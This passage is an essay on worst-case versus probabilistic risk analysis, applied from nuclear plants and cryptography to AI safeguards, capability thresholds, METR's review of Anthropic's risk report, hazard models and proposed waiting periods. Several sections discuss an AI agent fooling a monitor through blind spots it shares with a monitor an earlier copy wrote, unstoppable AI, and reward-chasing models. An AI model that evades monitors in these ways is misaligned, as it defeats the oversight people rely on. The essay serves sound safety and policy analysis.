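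Regulators instead licensed plants using the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts thought could happen. For a typical American plant, this was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. The plant's owner had to show that people living nearby would receive less than a fixed dose of radiation. Engineers could calculate how much steam would escape and how strong the building had to be to hold it.

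Experts used their judgment to decide which accidents were credible, and they tended to assume that a plant able to survive the biggest of these could survive smaller ones. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, tested this assumption with probabilistic risk assessment. Rasmussen's team listed many possible faults and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and containment fails one time in ten. The chance of a release by that route is one in a million per year.

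Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of the different routes to a melted core and estimated the total chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Small leaks, equipment faults and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

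Probabilistic assessment leaves out any failure nobody thought to list. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables. Several safety systems that engineers had treated as separate failed together because their cables ran through the same space. A committee that reviewed Rasmussen's work in 1978 thought he had greatly understated its uncertainties. American regulators have since used both methods, requiring plants to withstand a fixed set of accidents and using probabilities to find the most important weaknesses.

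Cryptographers assume a stronger opponent than reactor engineers do. Their standard attacker knows exactly how the cipher works, reads every message and can often get messages of its choice encrypted. But it doesn't know the key, and its computing power is limited. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

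An omniscient attacker would already know the key, so a cryptographer who took omniscience as the baseline would have no reason to prefer a 128-bit key to a four-digit PIN. Even the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses that key, would fail against this attacker. It is secure against unlimited intelligence and computing power, but only while the attacker doesn't have the key.

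In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks when it makes sense to plan for the worst. He discusses a rule attributed to US Vice President Dick Cheney, that the government should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Sunstein objects that precautions have worst cases too. For example, a regulator who bans a drug because of a rare side effect may leave more people to die of the disease it treats. He is more sympathetic to planning for the worst when nobody can estimate the probabilities, the outcome would be catastrophic and the precaution is affordable.

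Such planning usually uses maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule can't be used to choose between options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. If the chemistry company assumes a hostile, all-powerful agent, the worst outcome is the same with one lock on the door as with ten. Under maximin, the company's only sensible choices are then to do without the agent or to find one that wouldn't be hostile.

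### A choice between two safeguards

Suppose the agent's supplier can afford one of two safeguards. With safeguard M, a second AI monitors the agent and a person can cut its power. Safeguard D changes the agent's design so that it stops and asks whenever it gains a new kind of access. The numbers that follow are invented.

Let *p* be the probability that the supplier ends up with an AI that no outside barrier can stop (the extreme case). The probability that it ends up with a dangerous but limited AI (the limited case) is 0.4 − *p*, and the probability that it builds nothing dangerous is 0.6. Without safeguards, the chance of a disaster is 0.9 in the extreme case and 0.3 in the limited case. M lowers that chance by 0.2 in the limited case and has no effect in the extreme case. D lowers it by 0.05 in the limited case and by 0.3 in the extreme case.

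If the supplier considers only the extreme case, M is worthless and D is clearly right. If it weights each case by its probability, the total reductions in risk are

M: 0.2 × (0.4 − *p*) = 0.08 − 0.2*p*

D: 0.05 × (0.4 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.02 + 0.25*p*.

These are equal when 0.45*p* = 0.06, so M is better until *p* exceeds about 0.13.

| *p* | Risk removed by M (percentage points) | Risk removed by D (percentage points) |
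|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.13 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 12.0 |

A supplier that followed Cheney's rule at *p* = 0.01 would choose D and give up more than two-thirds of the protection it could have had. Ignoring the extreme case also reduces protection if *p* is large. At *p* = 0.2, a supplier that chose M would give up three percentage points.

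The extreme case has to mean something physically possible, such as an AI far enough ahead of everyone to get past any monitor. If *p* referred to a literally omniscient machine, *p* would be zero and D would never be worth choosing over M.

The supplier doesn't need an exact figure for *p*, only an average, because both formulas are linear in *p*. If it trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives *p* = 0.01 and the other 0.3, the average is 0.155 and D is slightly better. Giving the higher forecast half the weight can therefore be enough to change the decision, but only if the supplier averages the forecasts instead of picking the one it finds more convincing.

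### How much worse the extreme case would be

The example counts every disaster as equally bad, and a defender of the extreme baseline should object to that. A limited AI might kill thousands of people, while an unstoppable one might kill everybody. If a disaster in the extreme case is *w* times as bad, the point at which D overtakes M becomes

*p* = 0.06 / (0.15 + 0.3*w*).

With *w* = 10 this is about 0.02, and with *w* = 100 it is about 0.002. Someone who thinks extinction is 100 times as bad as a disaster civilisation survives should therefore choose D even if the extreme case has only a 1% chance.

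The critic's best answer is that *w* multiplies D's effect in the extreme case, which nobody knows. The supplier can test a monitor on agents it already has, but nobody has tested a design change on an AI that no barrier could stop. If D would cut the risk in the extreme case by 0.03 instead of 0.3, the crossover returns to 0.13 even with *w* = 10. The extreme baseline makes D look valuable largely because it concentrates on the case where D's effect is hardest to measure.

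The defender could also point out that a safeguard can change what people build. If good monitoring persuades the supplier that it is safe to continue development, *p* may rise. At *p* = 0.05, M removes seven percentage points of risk. That reduction would be cancelled if the supplier's confidence moved eight points of probability from "nothing dangerous" to the extreme case, where the chance of disaster is 0.9.

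But if the gradualists are right that the limited AI will come first, the supplier has to survive that AI before D's main benefit matters, and can use what it learns to improve D. This favours M, unless the takeoff lasts only days.

Mowshowitz similarly thinks people reacting to METR's November report are in danger of treating superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline instead of a possibility. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, but also if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. By the same reasoning, a supplier with enough money should buy both M and D before spending more on perfecting either.

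### Finding what a safeguard depends on

The figure of 0.2 for M is based on the assumption that a limited agent can't fool its monitor. Considering the extreme case helps expose such assumptions. An all-knowing agent would know how the monitor works, so the analyst can ask whether a limited agent might know this too.

AI now writes much of the software at AI companies. At Anthropic, it writes most of the code that goes into production, according to Webull's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. If an earlier copy of an agent wrote the monitor that watches it, the two could share blind spots, and the agent could exploit them without being a superintelligence.

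Suppose the supplier now thinks there is an even chance that the agent can fool the monitor, in which case M cuts the risk by only 0.02. M's average effect in the limited case falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and the crossover falls from 0.13 to about 0.07. If *p* is 0.1, the better choice is now D instead of M. The supplier realized that an AI might be able to fool the monitor by imagining an all-powerful one, but it changed its decision because this possibility lowered its estimate of M's effect on a limited AI.

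The Omni Test can expose weaknesses without distorting a risk analysis if analysts still use probabilities to decide which to fix first. At Browns Ferry, asking what would happen if every cable failed at once would have revealed that the cables shared a space, though no engineer expected them all to fail. Engineers would still have needed probabilities to decide whether to move the cables or replace the valves first.

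An analysis that removes the agent's limits one at a time leaves out failures that only an impossible machine could cause, but it can also miss failures that occur only when several limits are removed together. For example, a safeguard might hold if the agent had the supervisor's password or could predict when she was at lunch, but fail if both were true.

### Capability thresholds and METR's review

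AI companies mostly name an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. According to the notes *Autonomy Threat Models*, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the ability to fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers.

A capability threshold is also a bounding case, but it is set far below omniscience. A company that uses one argues that its current model is too weak to cause a certain kind of disaster, so it doesn't yet need stronger safeguards. This argument fails if the model is stronger than the company thinks, or if a model below the threshold is still dangerous.

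METR found both problems in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was "very low". Its tests of what the model could do unaided had mostly become too easy to be informative, so it relied on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

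The lowest answer they could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that a person who chose it might have meant 0% or 49%. The supplier in the example above couldn't use such an answer to choose a safeguard, because its choice changes at 13%. METR recommended letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option for less than 1%.

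The wording may also have pushed employees towards reassuring answers. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had reconsidered and become more pessimistic about the model. It didn't contact those who had given the reassuring answer, although they could have misunderstood the question too. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a "no".

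METR's more basic criticism is that the danger the threshold was supposed to mark could arrive before the threshold is reached. An AI might run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. Research wouldn't be fully automated, but the AI could still speed up AI progress enormously. Nuclear regulators had made a similar mistake when they concentrated on breaks in the largest pipe and neglected small leaks.

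METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Such a record is reasonable evidence for assessing a model after its release, but it can't justify the release itself because nobody has it beforehand. It also can't help assess models that a company keeps in-house.

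By August, Anthropic was less confident. It still judged that its models were below the threshold and that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also warned that its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. It rated the risk from automated research as "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", because of recent cybersecurity incidents. These labels show which way the risk is moving, but not whether it has doubled or grown tenfold.

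### A hazard model with a rival

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a continuous measure of danger instead of a threshold that divides models into those below it and those above. In the paper, a leading country and a follower both develop AI from the point where it automates the engineering part of AI research to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months.

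The hazard λ is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

F is how capable the AI is and S is how much safety research people have done. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having an AI of that ability in use, even if nobody builds anything new. The second is the danger of building something new whose properties nobody knows. Safety research lowers both. In Gan's calibration, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.

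Adding up the hazard over time gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets that probability at 75% for a leader that goes at full speed, which makes H about 1.39, and assumes three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also runs a lower case of 25%. He says the numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the real risk.

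The most useful result is that a cap on monthly risk can make catastrophe more likely. The cap forces the leader to slow down whenever the hazard gets too high. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the leader is alone, but raises the world's risk from 80% to 97% if a rival is racing at full speed. The leader slows down late in the process, when AI is most dangerous, so the rival catches up and the world has two very dangerous programmes for longer.

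| Policy of the leading country | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

The ranking of policies also depends on what happens after a country builds the strongest AI. In the middle column, the first country to do so is assumed to end the danger from both programmes, for example by using its AI to defend the world. This amounts to assuming that the winner has something close to a decisive strategic advantage and the wisdom to use it well. Without this assumption, in the last column, the pause goes from being the best policy in the table to being worse than steady slow progress with a lot of safety research.

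An analyst who starts from one all-powerful AI would never see these reversals, because that baseline has no rival. Gan's model works like a baseline used as a design test, except that it tests policies instead of AI systems. Even a reader who doubts the 75% can learn from it that a policy that looks safe for one country could be dangerous with two. But the size of each effect depends on the invented inputs, so the table is poor evidence that a real pause would cut the risk to 29%.

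Gan's analysis of an agreement between the two countries shows how useful an imperfect safeguard can be. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to a pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if it cheats and the other side finds out in time. Cheating doesn't pay once the chance of being caught reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

Inspectors who would catch only about one violation in three could be enough to deter both sides from cheating, but an analyst who assumed an all-knowing cheater would see no point in having them.

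The inspectors have to get better during the pause, though, because both countries keep adding chips, and a follower that starts cheating later could catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the beginning of the pause but fewer than six after two years. In the example, by month 19 the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

### Waiting periods

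At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a law to slow down recursive self-improvement. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei compares the proposal to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

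The length of the wait matters a lot if improvement compounds. Ignoring training time, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 14-day wait 26. If each generation doubled the speed of research, four generations would make it 16 times as fast, six would make it 64 times as fast, and 26 would make it about 67 million times as fast, though a shortage of chips would limit progress long before that. Even the proposed law would permit very rapid progress, but it would rule out a takeoff in which dozens of generations of models build their successors within weeks.

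A waiting period wouldn't prevent a single model from making an enormous leap. It also might not apply to a series of small improvements, each too slight to count as "much more capable". And it protects people only if the new model can't do serious harm while they study it.

Amodei uses a baseline mainly as a forecast. He expects AI that can build its own successor without human help to be possible soon, and he wants a rule in place before then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on what people do, and so rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster.

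The example of the two safeguards leaves this out, since neither M nor D is supposed to change *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.1, and a waiting period would give people time to stop half of the extreme cases at the limited stage. The wait would then move 0.05 of probability from a case with a 0.9 chance of disaster to one with a 0.3 chance, reducing the risk by three percentage points. An analyst who assumes that the all-powerful AI has already arrived would find no value in the wait.

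Some critics doubt that the proposal is strong enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts expect the most dangerous advances to remain possible under it, and that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's call for mandatory risk assessments but can't see how to write the requirement to keep an unwilling company from gaming it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, has the opposite worry, objecting that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. His objection resembles Sunstein's criticism that a precaution can bring its own worst case.

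### Limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed people. These could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

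Altman and Brockman's concern comes from the extreme end of the scale, but their proposal treats the baseline as a bounding case. Cryptographers assume that their attacker has limited computing power and hope they are right. AI companies would try to make a similar assumption true by agreeing not to build an AI stronger than their safeguards can handle. A safeguard such as M could then be valuable for as long as everyone kept the agreement.

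This requires a way to measure how strong a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models, tested on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

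Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree on a first limit and that none cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better in some specific way. This avoids one of the problems METR found at Anthropic. A company that sets a threshold for each dangerous ability has to think of the ability first, whereas a limit on a general measure could also trigger caution about abilities nobody has listed.

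A general measure is useful as a bound only if it rises with danger, and perplexity often doesn't. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

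Models with similar scores on Pachocki's measure can differ widely in capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 both score about 0.90 on the measure, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, at 0.876, but scores only 137 on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

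Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage of training might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the companies and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. Using several measures makes it less likely that a dangerous model will pass them all. But somebody has to decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results, as they would have for GPT-4.5 and o3.
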